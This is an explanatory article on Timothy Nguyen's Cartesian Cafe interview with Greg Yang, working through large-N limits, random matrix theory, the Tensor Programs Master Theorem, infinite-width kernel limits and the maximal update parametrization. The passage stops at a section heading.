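# Timothy Nguyen's Cartesian Cafe interview with Greg Yang on Tensor Programs

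## What is the interview, and what does it set out to explain?

"Large N Limits: Random Matrices & Neural Networks" is an episode of The Cartesian Cafe, a podcast in which the mathematician Timothy Nguyen works through a scientific subject with an expert guest. It was released on 4 January 2023 and runs for just over three hours. The guest is Greg Yang, then a researcher at Microsoft Research, and the subject is Tensor Programs, his mathematical theory of very wide neural networks, which have a great many artificial neurons in each layer. They write formulas and draw pictures on a shared whiteboard as they talk, as is usual on the podcast. Nguyen had covered quantum computing with Scott Aaronson and the unsolvability of the quintic equation with Grant Sanderson in the same way in the preceding months.

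Yang's home page informally defines a tensor program as a computation built from only two operations, multiplying by matrices and applying a function to each entry of a list separately. Practically everything in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) fits that description. The theory gives a way to work out what any such computation tends towards as the network gets wider. By January 2023 it filled five numbered technical papers. Yang calls the writing in the original paper, which came before those five, very dense, and he admits that the series has a reputation for being hard to read.

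According to the episode's page, The Cartesian Cafe's *Greg Yang* (2023), the interview aims to fit all this into one conversation by placing it under a much older idea, the large-N limit. A large-N limit is the behavior a random system settles into as the number of its parts, N, grows without bound. In the standard example, ten coin tosses can easily come out 70 per cent heads, but the share of heads in a million tosses almost never strays more than a fifth of a percentage point from half. That share can be predicted closely without knowing how any single coin fell. The law of large numbers makes this precise, and the central limit theorem describes the small deviations that remain. Mathematicians later asked the same kind of question about random matrices, which are large tables filled with random numbers. An untrained neural network is mostly a stack of such tables, so the same question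 applies to it, with the network's width as N.

Yang also described the study of large random networks as a nonlinear random matrix theory outside the podcast, in an abstract on *Tensor Programs* for a talk at MIT during his Microsoft years. "Nonlinear" refers to the functions that a network applies between one matrix and the next, which classical random matrix theory leaves out.

The episode appears to have no published transcript, so readers can check its argument only against the outline of time-stamped chapter titles and the papers listed underneath.

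### Host and guest

Nguyen came to machine learning from mathematical physics. He earned his first degree at Caltech and his doctorate at MIT, where he wrote his 2011 thesis on gauge theory, the mathematics behind the forces of particle physics. He then spent three years at the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics and three at Michigan State University, where he worked on the foundations of quantum field theory. He left for industry in mid-2017, joining Google as a research software engineer, and in 2023 the HowTheLightGetsIn festival billed him as a researcher at Google DeepMind. He had also used a whiteboard format before, in 2016 animations about his own work on path integrals and two-dimensional Yang–Mills theory.

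Nguyen is also closer to the subject than most interviewers would be. He has published much more in physics and geometry than in machine learning, but one of his two machine-learning papers uses infinitely wide networks.

Yang took two breaks while studying at Harvard. He spent one becoming a DJ and the other teaching himself mathematics, and the interview has a chapter on each. The geometer Shing-Tung Yau advised his bachelor's degree in mathematics and Alexander Rush his master's in computer science, according to the biography for Yang's July 2023 talk, *The unreasonable effectiveness of mathematics in large scale deep learning*. His undergraduate thesis won Harvard's Hoopes Prize. According to the interview's chapter list, he then went to Microsoft Research thanks to two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

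Six months after the episode, Yang co-founded xAI with Elon Musk and others. xAI's founding statement (2023) listed muTransfer, the tuning method discussed at the end of the interview, among the techniques its team had introduced. Yang moved to an informal advisory role in January 2026, according to headlines collected in DoNews' *xAI*. xAI merged with SpaceX the following month, and in May Musk announced that it would cease to be a separate company.

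### How the three hours are spent

| Part | Starts at | Length | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction | 0:00:00 | 37 min | Yang's biography, then an outline of the argument |
| II. Classical probability theory | 0:37:03 | 36 min | Law of large numbers, central limit theorem |
| III. Random matrix theory | 1:12:46 | 18 min | The semicircle law for large random matrices |
| IV. Tensor Programs | 1:31:03 | 38 min | The Master Theorem and the general definition |
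| V. Neural networks and machine learning | 2:09:05 | 51 min, plus a closing minute | Limits of wide networks, hyperparameter transfer |

Nguyen and Yang reach their first worked example of a neural network, a small one with three layers, after more than two hours. They first spend 92 minutes on mathematics, a good part of it on technique. About twelve minutes go to explicit computations with the moment method, which identifies the distribution of a random quantity from the averages of its powers, and which they need again shortly afterwards for random matrices. They spend less than half as long on the theory's practical benefit, hyperparameter transfer, which is a way to tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. It gets under six minutes at the very end.

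Yang did the work in roughly the reverse order. He recalls that most of the basic experiments on hyperparameter transfer, the subject of the fifth paper, were finished before he began writing the second. He says he completed the papers in between to give the fifth enough of a foundation. The interview builds the theory from the bottom up, which suits a mathematician but leaves very little time for evidence that the method works on real models.

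Anyone who wants the motivation without the derivations can turn to Yang's earlier, shorter conversation with Daniel Bashir, The Gradient Podcast's *Greg Yang on Communicating Research, Tensor Programs, and µTransfer* (2022). It runs a little over an hour and, judging by its section titles, more of it covers how Yang came to the research and how he presents it.

In his description of the interview, Nguyen says the last part covers applications to "a (rare!) rigorous theory of neural networks". Rigorous here means theorems with proofs, rather than rules of thumb that engineers have found to work. "Rare" was fair in early 2023 but may be becoming less so. Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve co-authors have since argued, citing five separate lines of evidence, that a rigorous theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge. Imbue's *learning mechanics* summarizes their case, but Imbue supported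 the research and is not a neutral judge of it.

### Layers, weights and learning rates

The argument needs a handful of terms from machine learning. A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and turns it into another list, such as a score for each animal that the photograph might show. It does this in stages called layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, the weight matrix, and then applies a simple function φ to every entry of the result:

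h = Wx, output = φ(h)

A common choice of φ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each entry of the output is a neuron, and the number of neurons in a layer is its width, n. Between two layers of width n the weight matrix has n × n entries, so a width of 1,000 means a million weights and a width of 10,000 means a hundred million. Written out for a single neuron, the multiplication is a long sum:

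hᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Training finds good values for the weights. In practice, the weights start as random numbers, usually drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, which is called random initialisation. If they all started equal, every neuron in a layer would compute the same thing and receive the same correction, so a layer of a thousand neurons would be no more useful than a single neuron. Random initialisation makes the neurons differ. It also makes each hᵢ a sum of n random terms, and the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem describe how such sums behave.

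From that random start, gradient descent improves the weights. The programmer picks a loss L, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Calculus gives the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. The algorithm takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many thousands of times:

new W = old W − η × (gradient of L)

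The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Its effect is easiest to see with a single weight w and loss ½kw², where the constant k measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is kw, so each step multiplies w by (1 − ηk). If ηk is 0.01, each step removes one per cent of the remaining error, and training is slow. If ηk is 1, a single step reaches the minimum. If ηk is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before, so the error grows without limit.

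Gradient descent sets a network's weights, but somebody has to choose the learning rate η before training starts. Such a setting is called a hyperparameter, and the spread of the initial random weights is another. People traditionally choose hyperparameters by trial and error. They train the network, see how well it does, change a setting and train it again. With four hyperparameters and five candidate values for each, trying every combination takes 625 training runs, or a bit over ten hours if each run takes a minute. When a single run uses the whole budget, the model is, in the phrase Yang uses, "too expensive to train more than once", so its makers have to choose the settings without testing them at full size.

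Tuning a small network instead and copying its settings to the big one fails if done naively, as a toy model shows. Let the output be a weighted sum of n inputs, f = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with every input of size about 1, a target value y, and loss ½(f − y)². One step of gradient descent changes each weight wᵢ by −η(f − y)xᵢ. Multiplying each change by its input and adding the results gives the change in the output, roughly −ηn(f − y). The error f − y is therefore multiplied by (1 − ηn), the same formula as before with n in place of k. At n = 100, the ideal learning rate is 0.01, and the error vanishes in one step. At n = 1,000, the same rate gives a multiplier of −9, so the error grows ninefold in size with every step and training diverges.

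The toy model has a simple fix, because a learning rate proportional to 1/n behaves the same at every width. A real network has several layers, and each may need a different rule. Finding those rules means working out how every quantity in the network behaves as n grows, both at initialization and during training. This is a large-N problem, which is why the interview starts with the law of large numbers and ends with practical advice about learning rates.

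### What Yang wants the theory for

One of the biographical chapters, about a minute and a half long, is titled "I really want to make AGI happen (back in 2012)". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Yang therefore had this ambition well before he developed the theory, since he wrote Tensor Programs I to V, the papers the episode lists, during his years at Microsoft.

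Yang was more specific later. On his home page, after he joined xAI, he described his ultimate goal as a "Theory of Everything" for large-scale deep learning. The theory should identify the optimal way to scale neural networks and provide an understanding of large models robust enough to guide work on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend).

The first of these aims has substantial support, including hyperparameter transfer and what Yang calls his Optimal Scaling Thesis, the claim that limits of infinite size are the key to designing large finite models well, whatever one takes "size" to mean. The second remains an aspiration. People can presumably oversee a system better when they can calculate how it will behave, but Yang does not spell out any connection, and none of his summaries of the individual papers further down the same page mentions safety.

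The interview has the same emphasis. No chapter title mentions alignment or risk. The closest is "Current problems with deep learning", a two-and-a-half-minute chapter that comes right before the discussion of hyperparameter transfer, so the problems are most likely about tuning.

In public, Yang has mostly talked about the theory as a way to make AI more capable. When xAI launched, he posted that such a theory would be central to taking AI "to the next level" (Digital Trends, *Elon Musk's new AI company aims to 'understand the universe'*, 2023). In November 2023, in an abstract for a lecture at the Fields Institute in Toronto, he called hyperparameter transfer a critical component of frontier systems, including xAI's Grok, and added that the field's open questions give mathematicians "direct control over the future of intelligence" (Yang, *The unreasonable effectiveness of (nonlinear) random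 matrix theory in artificial intelligence*, 2023). That is a recruiting pitch and should probably be read with some caution, but a cheaper way to tune very large models is useful to anyone who trains them.

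## How do random matrices lead to tensor programs?

Each neuron in an untrained network adds up many random terms, so the interview's mathematics starts with sums of random numbers.

### Sums of random numbers

Let X₁, X₂, … be independent draws from one distribution with average μ. By the law of large numbers,

(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N)/N → μ as N grows, with probability one.

Now suppose the draws have mean 0 and variance 1, where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The plain average shrinks to zero, which is not very informative. Dividing by √N instead of N keeps the sum at a constant typical size:

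S = (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N)/√N

By the central limit theorem, the distribution of S approaches the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever distribution the draws came from.

According to The Cartesian Cafe's chapter list, Nguyen and Yang prove this by the moment method. The k-th moment of a random quantity is the average of its k-th power. No other distribution has the same moments as the Gaussian, so it is enough to show that each moment of S tends to the Gaussian one. (This assumes that the draws have finite moments. A standard truncation argument deals with the rest.)

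The fourth moment is the average of S⁴, which expands to 1/N² times the sum of all products XᵢXⱼXₖXₗ. The draws are independent with mean zero, so a product averages to zero if any draw appears in it exactly once. Only products whose indices match up in pairs can have a nonzero average. There are three ways to pair four positions, since the first can go with the second, the third or the fourth. Each pairing allows N(N − 1) choices of two different draws, and each resulting product averages to 1, so after division by N² each pairing contributes 1 − 1/N. The N products in which all four indices agree contribute only about 1/N in total. The fourth moment therefore tends to 3 as N grows. For coin tosses scored +1 and −1, it is exactly 3 − 2/N, which is 2.8 for ten tosses and 2.998 for a thousand.

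The same count works for every even moment and gives the number of ways to pair off that many objects: 1, 3, 15, 105 and so on. Odd moments go to zero because an odd number of positions cannot pair off. These are the moments of the Gaussian.

### The same count for a matrix

A random matrix is a table of random numbers instead of a list. Let M be an N × N symmetric matrix (Mᵢⱼ = Mⱼᵢ) whose entries are otherwise independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Its eigenvalues are the N numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, meaning that M only scales v by the factor λ. Random matrix theory studies how these eigenvalues are distributed when N is large.

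The moment method applies because the average of λᵏ over all the eigenvalues equals 1/N times the trace of Mᵏ, the sum of its diagonal entries. For the fourth moment that is

(1/N) × the sum over i, j, k, l of Mᵢⱼ Mⱼₖ Mₖₗ Mₗᵢ

Once again an entry that appears only once makes the product average to zero, and once again there are three pairings. But the indices now form a closed loop, i → j → k → l → i, and the loop limits how many of them remain free:

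- Matching the first entry with the second, and the third with the fourth, forces k = i. That leaves i, j and l free, so there are N³ products averaging 1/N² each. With the 1/N in front, the contribution is 1.
- Matching the second with the third, and the fourth with the first, forces l = j and also contributes 1.
- Matching the first with the third, and the second with the fourth, forces k = i and l = j together. Only two indices remain free, and the contribution is 1/N, which vanishes.

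The fourth moment therefore tends to 2, where the Gaussian has 3. If the four positions sit on a circle and a straight line joins each matched pair, the pairing that drops out is the one whose lines cross. This holds for every even moment:

| Moment | All pairings (Gaussian) | Non-crossing pairings (eigenvalues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 1 |
| 4th | 3 | 2 |
| 6th | 15 | 5 |
| 8th | 105 | 14 |

The numbers in the last column are the Catalan numbers, which turn up all over combinatorics. They are the even moments of exactly one distribution, with density

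ρ(λ) = √(4 − λ²)/(2π) for λ between −2 and 2, and zero elsewhere.

Its graph is half an ellipse, or a semicircle if the axes are rescaled, so the result is called the semicircle law. The physicist Eugene Wigner found it in the 1950s while studying the energy levels of heavy atomic nuclei. About 61 per cent of the eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the share outside the range from −2 to 2 tends to zero. A Gaussian with the same variance has almost 5 per cent of its probability outside that range.

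### Following vectors instead of entries

The counting argument relies on multiplying the matrix out into its individual entries, which stops working in a neural network. *Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) gives the example A = D₂BD₁B, where B is a random matrix and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices whose entries come from multiplying a vector by B and then applying a function such as tanh. Products like this appear as the Jacobian of a network, the matrix that describes how a small change in one layer's signal affects a later layer. The entries of A depend on one another in complicated ways, so expanding in them is hopeless, and the tanh prevents a clean expansion in the entries of B.

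Yang gets around this by following vectors. If z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian coordinates, the average of zᵀMz over z equals the trace of M. We can therefore compute the moments of M from the vectors z, Mz, M²z and so on, and the method still works if we apply a function between two multiplications. When the matrices are large, the coordinates of each vector behave like independent draws from a single distribution. Two vectors' coordinates at the same position are usually correlated, but in the same way at every position, so a few correlated random variables can represent a few very long vectors.

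A tensor program is a computation of this kind. It starts from some random vectors of length n and some random n × n matrices, and it builds new vectors with two instructions:

- **MatMul:** from a matrix W and a vector x, form Wx or Wᵀx, where the transpose Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
- **Nonlin:** from vectors x¹, …, xᵏ and a fixed function φ of k variables, form the vector whose coordinate at each position α is φ(x¹_α, …, xᵏ_α).

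A network layer of width n is a MatMul followed by a Nonlin. The entries of each weight matrix W are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. For each index i, the i-th coordinates of the starting vectors are drawn jointly from the same fixed Gaussian distribution, independently of the other indices. The instructions stay the same as n grows.

The Master Theorem assigns to each vector h in the program a random variable Z(h), which stands for the distribution of its coordinates. Suppose that every φ in the program is polynomially bounded, meaning that it grows no faster than some power of its inputs. Then for any vectors h¹, …, hᵏ in the program and any polynomially bounded function ψ,

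(1/n) × the sum over α of ψ(h¹_α, …, hᵏ_α) → E ψ(Z(h¹), …, Z(hᵏ))

with probability one, where E denotes the average over the random variables. If the program contains no matrices, this is just the law of large numbers. In the interview, Nguyen and Yang reach the theorem by way of random matrices and give the general definition of a tensor program only afterwards.

The theorem is useful because fixed rules determine the Z's. For a Nonlin, Z(φ(x)) = φ(Z(x)). If the program has not used the matrix W before, Z(Wx) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ² E[Z(x)²], independent of everything earlier. It is Gaussian by the central limit theorem, since each coordinate of Wx is a sum of n small random terms. If the program also multiplies W by another vector y, Z(Wx) and Z(Wy) have covariance σ² E[Z(x)Z(y)].

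The difficult case is a product Wx where x itself depends on an earlier product with the transpose, Wᵀy. Then Z(Wx) is the same Gaussian plus a correction:

σ² × the sum over such y of Z(y) × E[∂Z(x)/∂G(Wᵀy)]

where G(Wᵀy) is the Gaussian part of Z(Wᵀy), so the derivative measures how strongly x responds to it. The reason is an identity from elementary algebra, y·(Wx) = (Wᵀy)·x. If x overlaps with Wᵀy, then Wx must overlap with y to the same extent. Remarkably, no other correction is needed. A version of this term was already familiar as the Onsager correction in message-passing algorithms, which recover a signal from noisy measurements and subtract the term explicitly.

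### An example: multiplying twice by the same matrix

Let W be a symmetric random matrix with entries of variance 1/n, and let x be a random vector with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. A symmetric matrix is its own transpose, so using it twice calls for the correction. The i-th coordinate of W(Wx) splits into two parts:

(Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ²) xᵢ + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ᵢ Wᵢⱼ Wⱼₖ xₖ

The bracket adds up n squares that average 1/n each, so by the law of large numbers it tends to 1. The double sum consists of roughly n² tiny, uncorrelated terms and behaves like a Gaussian g with variance 1, independent of x. Hence

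W(Wx) ≈ x + g

The average squared coordinate of W(Wx) is 1 + 1 = 2, so W(Wx) has about twice the squared length of x. Treating the second W as a new, independent random matrix would leave out the x term and give an average of 1.

The squared length of W(Wx) is also xᵀW⁴x, whose average over x is the trace of W⁴. Dividing by n gives the fourth moment of the eigenvalues, so the 2 here is the semicircle's fourth moment, obtained without counting pairings. Multiplying by W a third time gives W³x ≈ g′ + Wx, where g′ is a Gaussian with variance 2 (the average squared coordinate of W²x) and covariance 1 with Wx (the average product of the coordinates of W²x and x). The average squared coordinate of W³x is then 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 5, which is the semicircle's sixth moment by the same argument.

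Yang proves the whole law this way by showing that the coefficients obey the recursion that defines the Catalan numbers. Formally, he writes W as A + Aᵀ, because the matrices in a tensor program have no built-in symmetry. In the same paper, he proves the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of AᵀA for a random matrix A. Both laws were decades old, and he presents the new proofs as a benchmark for the framework. He grants that his calculation may implicitly involve much the same combinatorics.

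The method is most useful for nonlinear matrices such as D₂BD₁B. Earlier researchers had calculated how much a random network's Jacobian stretches signals in different directions, which helped people train networks as deep as 10,000 layers. But the calculation assumed a form of independence between the weights and the signals passing through them, which the researchers had checked only by experiment. Yang proved that assumption for untrained networks of any architecture that a tensor program can express. Others have since used his theorem. *An Infinite-Width Analysis on the Jacobian-Regularised Training of a Neural Network* (Kim and Yang, 2024; this is Hongseok Yang, not Greg) applies it to find the joint limit of a network's output and its Jacobian.

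### Why the theorem is true

The proof goes through the program one vector at a time. The starting vectors satisfy the theorem by the law of large numbers. Suppose the theorem holds for all the vectors so far, and the next instruction forms Ah from a matrix A and an existing vector h. If the program has used A before, each earlier product constrains A by fixing the value of A, or of Aᵀ, on one vector.

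A Gaussian matrix is still Gaussian after conditioning on such constraints. Given these constraints, A has the same distribution as a known matrix plus an independent copy of A with a few directions removed. The number of constraints stays fixed as n grows, so the missing directions have little effect. The known matrix sends h to a combination of earlier vectors. The coefficients are averages over coordinates, and these averages converge by assumption. The independent copy adds nearly independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate. A law of large numbers for weakly correlated Gaussians then gives the result for the new vector.

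Two complications take up much of the full proof. Functions with jumps, such as the derivative of max(x, 0), could prevent convergence, but averaging over the fresh Gaussian noise smooths them out. The coefficients could also grow without bound if some vectors became linearly dependent only in the limit. Yang rules this out by showing that any linear relation among the Z's also holds exactly among the vectors once n is large enough.

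### What fits into a program

Two instructions may seem too few for modern networks, but most architectures need little more.

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small filter at every position. As a program, it has one vector for each position and one matrix for each cell of the filter. The output at a position is a sum of matrix-vector products, and the program reuses the same matrices at every position. The width n is the number of channels, the features that the network computes at each position. *Tensor Programs I* (2019) includes an instruction for adding vectors mainly to make convolutions and skip connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output) easier to write, although Nonlin could also add them.

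Attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to each other, needs one real addition to the tensor program language, the ability to use single numbers. Attention produces such a number when it compares two words by multiplying their vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. In *Tensor Programs IIb* (2021), Yang and Etai Littwin use an extended language in which programs can contain single numbers and feed them into the functions φ. One example is the average of a vector's coordinates, which the Master Theorem shows converges to a constant. The extension also covers normalization layers, which rescale a vector by its own mean and variance.

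Attention scores become constant in the limit only if one divides the sum by n. Standard practice is to divide by √n, which leaves the scores random however wide the network is, so the theorem needs a separate extension.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, works through the layers in reverse, multiplying by Wᵀ wherever the forward computation multiplies by W. It is therefore also a tensor program, one that uses both a matrix and its transpose. Training can be written as a tensor program too. With suitable scaling, a step of gradient descent changes Wx′ by a multiple of a vector from the backward computation. The multiplier contains the average of the coordinatewise products of x and x′, where x is the vector that W multiplied in that step. A network after a hundred steps is therefore a longer program. Adam and similar training algorithms process the gradient of each weight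 separately, which the earlier tensor program languages could not express. In *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023), Yang and Littwin added an instruction for this and proved the Master Theorem again. Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, use that version to work out how a very wide network's activations and outputs are distributed at each step of training.

*Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) compares true backpropagation with a simplified version that replaces Wᵀ with a new matrix independent of W. The simplified version has a purely Gaussian limit, while true backpropagation adds a term for the correlation between W and Wᵀ. That term is of higher order in depth, so it should matter less in deeper networks, but it can't simply be dropped at a fixed depth.

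### How wide is wide enough?

The 2020 Master Theorem describes the limit as the width n goes to infinity, but real networks have finite width. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so by itself it can't be used to determine whether a width of 1,000 is close to the limit. It also assumes that the program stays fixed as the width grows, so it doesn't cover a model that gets deeper or trains for more steps as it gets wider. The 2020 version also requires Gaussian weights, although Yang expected the result to hold more generally.

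*Tensor Programs IVb* partly addresses this by allowing non-Gaussian weights, provided that the functions in the program are smooth, and by showing that averages over coordinates differ from their limits by about 1/√n, up to slowly growing factors. Its programs can use transposes, so the rate also applies to training.

In July 2026 came a sharper statement for a narrower class of programs. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, bound the distance between all the vectors that a finite network computes and their Gaussian-based limits. They use the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance one would have to move the probability in one distribution to turn it into the other. After scaling each vector by the square root of its length, the distance is at most

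c × the sum over the hidden widths m of 1/√m

Making a network a hundred times wider therefore cuts the error bound to a tenth. The functions must be Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in their input. Most functions in common use meet this condition. The bound covers recurrent networks, which reuse one matrix at every time step. It also covers attention with the 1/n scaling, under an extra technical assumption.

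Agazzi and colleagues also tested the convergence on four kinds of network, drawing 5,000 random networks at each width n and comparing their outputs with the limit. The bound requires the error to shrink at least as fast as n to the power −0.5. They measured exponents of −0.58 for a recurrent network, −0.72 for a shallow network, −0.80 for a residual network and −0.92 for a network with four layers. All four errors shrank faster than the bound requires, and the true rates may be faster still, because the noise from sampling only 5,000 networks does not fall with width and flattens the curves. For ordinary fully connected networks, earlier work had already proved a rate of 1/n.

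The bound's weak point is the constant c, which depends on the program but not on the width. The theorem doesn't limit how fast c grows as the program gets longer, so the bound shows how the error falls with width but not how large it is at any particular width. The bound also applies only to the forward computation of an untrained network, without transposes. For trained networks, the general guarantee is still the one from 2023.

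## What does a neural network become when its width goes to infinity?

The Master Theorem gives a limit for any network that a tensor program can express, trained or untrained. The limit depends on how the initial weights and the learning rates scale with width. Judging by The Cartesian Cafe's chapter list, Nguyen and Yang discuss this for about 43 minutes, starting with an untrained network and then covering the different limits a network can have when trained.

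### Before training

Take a fully connected network whose weights are independent Gaussians of variance σ²/n, and feed it two inputs, x and x′. By the rules that come with the Master Theorem, each neuron's values on the two inputs are jointly Gaussian in the limit. If K(x, x′) is their covariance in one layer, the covariance in the next is

K_next(x, x′) = σ² E[φ(z)φ(z′)]

where z and z′ are Gaussians with the variances and covariance from the layer below. Applying this rule once per layer gives the covariance of the network's outputs.

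For example, let φ replace negative numbers with zero, let σ² = 2, and suppose that the first layer's values on x and x′ have variance 1 and no correlation. The second layer's values then have a correlation of 1/π, or 0.32, and the third layer's 0.49. The values for different inputs become more correlated with each layer, and one can calculate how fast without drawing any random weights.

A random function is a Gaussian process if its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The infinite-width limit of an untrained network is such a process, called the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP. Radford Neal derived it in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and other researchers proved it for deep fully connected networks in 2018. Their proof requires a fresh random matrix in every layer, so it fails for recurrent networks. *Tensor Programs I* extends the result to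 all standard architectures. In one demonstration, Yang ran a recurrent network of width 1,000 on two sentences, which gave one output after each word. The theory predicts that all 16 outputs are jointly Gaussian, and the simulated outputs at the ends of the two sentences fitted the predicted distribution.

The NNGP can also describe a network in which only the last layer is trained and the others keep their random weights. Describing a network in which every layer is trained takes a different calculation.

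### Training with a fixed kernel

Suppose that a small step of gradient descent trains the network f on one example x̄. To first order, the output at another input x changes by

−η Θ(x, x̄) × (derivative of the loss with respect to f(x̄))

where Θ(x, x̄) is the sum, over all weights θ, of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x̄)/∂θ. This Θ is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how strongly training on one input affects the output at another.

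In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes as they train. Arthur Jacot and two colleagues showed in 2018 that with a suitable scaling both complications disappear at infinite width. Θ converges to a fixed kernel at initialization, and it stays there throughout training. With squared loss and very small steps, the outputs then have an explicit formula:

f_t − f* = e^(−ηtΘ) (f₀ − f*)

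Here f* is the function that generated the labels and t is the training time. Each eigenvector of Θ is a pattern of errors that shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue. At ηt = 1, a pattern with eigenvalue 10 has almost vanished, while 90 per cent of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.1 remains. If the outputs start at zero and training runs to completion, the prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of Θ(x, xᵢ) over the training examples xᵢ, with the weights set so that predictions on those examples match their labels. This is regression with a fixed kernel, a much older and better understood method.

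Jacot's group proved this for plain fully connected networks. Yang (2020), in *Tensor Programs II*, proved that the kernel converges at initialization for any standard architecture, and *Tensor Programs IIb* extends the result about training. Researchers often simplify the analysis by treating Wᵀ in backpropagation as independent of W. Yang showed that this shortcut gives the right kernel at initialization if the output weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and appear nowhere else in the network. He also gives an example where this condition fails and the shortcut produces a wrong answer.

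The kernel limit made a lot of theory possible. The Kempner Institute's *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* describes exact equations for how test error falls with more data in this limit. But the network's internal features, the values its hidden neurons compute, stay as they were at random initialization. Microsoft Research's plain-language account of Tensor Programs IV, *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, points out that even the best NNGP and NTK models do worse than the corresponding finite networks.

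### One step at width 10,000

It may seem odd that a network can fit its data while its features stand still. A linear network with one hidden layer and a single number as input shows how this happens:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) x, with n = 10,000

The hidden weights Uᵢ start at a typical size of 1. In this example, the input is 1, the target is 2, the initial output is 0, and the loss is half the squared error. The NTK scaling starts the output weights Vᵢ at size 1/√n = 0.01, with a learning rate of ½ for the hidden weights and ½/n for the output weights. The maximal update parametrization (muP) instead starts the output weights at 1/n = 0.0001 and raises the hidden learning rate to ½n.

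The gradient for Uᵢ is the error, −2, times Vᵢ. One step therefore changes Uᵢ by Vᵢ under NTK scaling and by nVᵢ under muP. Apart from random fluctuations of a per cent or two, the results are:

| After one step | NTK scaling | muP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical change in a hidden weight | 0.01 | 1 |
| Typical change in an output weight | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Output (0 before) | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared hidden value (1 before) | 1.0001 | 2 |
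| Tangent kernel at this input (2 before) | 2.0002 | 4 |

Both networks reach the target output. Under NTK scaling, 10,000 hidden weights each change by a hundredth, and each change is multiplied by an output weight of about a hundredth. These contributions all have the same sign and add up to 1, and the changes in the output weights contribute the other 1. No single neuron changes noticeably. Under muP, the output moves by the same amount, but the hidden values change completely. This also changes the kernel, so the same error would now produce a correction twice as large.

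At width one million, the hidden weights would move by 0.001 under NTK scaling but by about 1 under muP. Feature learning means a change in the hidden values that does not vanish as the width grows.

### The space of scalings

These are two choices among infinitely many. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, the fourth Tensor Programs paper, classify a whole family of them, the abc-parametrizations. Three sets of exponents define each one:

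- **a:** the weight matrix of layer l is n^(−a_l) × w_l, where w_l contains the numbers that training adjusts.
- **b:** the entries of w_l start as Gaussians with standard deviation n^(−b_l).
- **c:** the learning rate is η n^(−c), where η does not depend on the width.

The exponents are partly redundant. A multiplier scales the gradient and then scales the updated w_l, so layer l has an effective learning rate of η n^(−s_l), where s_l = 2a_l + c. Multipliers and separate learning rates for each layer have the same effect, so the interview can absorb "a" into "c", as a note in its chapter list mentions.

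To see what a given choice does, suppose the output weights start at size n^(−p) and the output layer's learning rate scales as n^(−q). After a step or more, the output weights have size n^(−min(p, q)), and so do the gradients that reach the hidden neurons. An update to a hidden layer acts through a sum over n neurons whose terms mostly agree in sign, which multiplies its effect by n. The input layer sums over a fixed number of inputs and gets no such factor. The last hidden layer's values therefore change by about n^(−r), with

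r = min(p, q) − 1 + the smallest of s₁ + 1, s₂, …, s_L

where L is the number of hidden layers. The two ways in which the output can change are of size n^(1−q), through new output weights, and n^(1−p−r), through new hidden values. Given sensible initial sizes in the earlier layers, these three exponents divide the space into regions:

- **Unstable:** r is negative, or one of the two output changes grows with n. Hidden values or outputs blow up.
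- **Trivial:** everything stays bounded, but both output changes vanish, so the network's function never moves.
- **Kernel regime:** the output changes by order one and r is positive. Training is gradient descent with a fixed kernel.
- **Feature learning:** the output changes by order one and r = 0.

Yang and Hu's main theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, is that every stable and nontrivial abc-parametrization falls into exactly one of the last two regions. The kernel regime is defined separately, by how the output evolves, so the theorem is not true merely by definition. If the hidden values barely move, φ is nearly linear over the range they cover, and the output responds linearly to each update, which gives a fixed kernel. If they move by order one, the curvature of φ matters. With φ = tanh, for instance, doubling the learning rate can't keep doubling the effect, because tanh never exceeds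 1.

The proof assumes that the activation function φ is tanh or a smoothed version of max(x, 0), and that the number of training steps stays fixed as the width grows. Some assumption about φ is necessary because a linear network that trains only its first layer both learns features and follows a fixed kernel.

Feature learning also has a drawback. With r = 0, stability requires p to be at least 1, so the output weights start no larger than 1/n and the initial output tends to zero. Every random initialization then leads to the same trained function. People often train several copies of a network and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty, but in this limit the copies don't disagree. Yoshua Bengio raises this problem in Microsoft Research's article.

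### Where muP comes from

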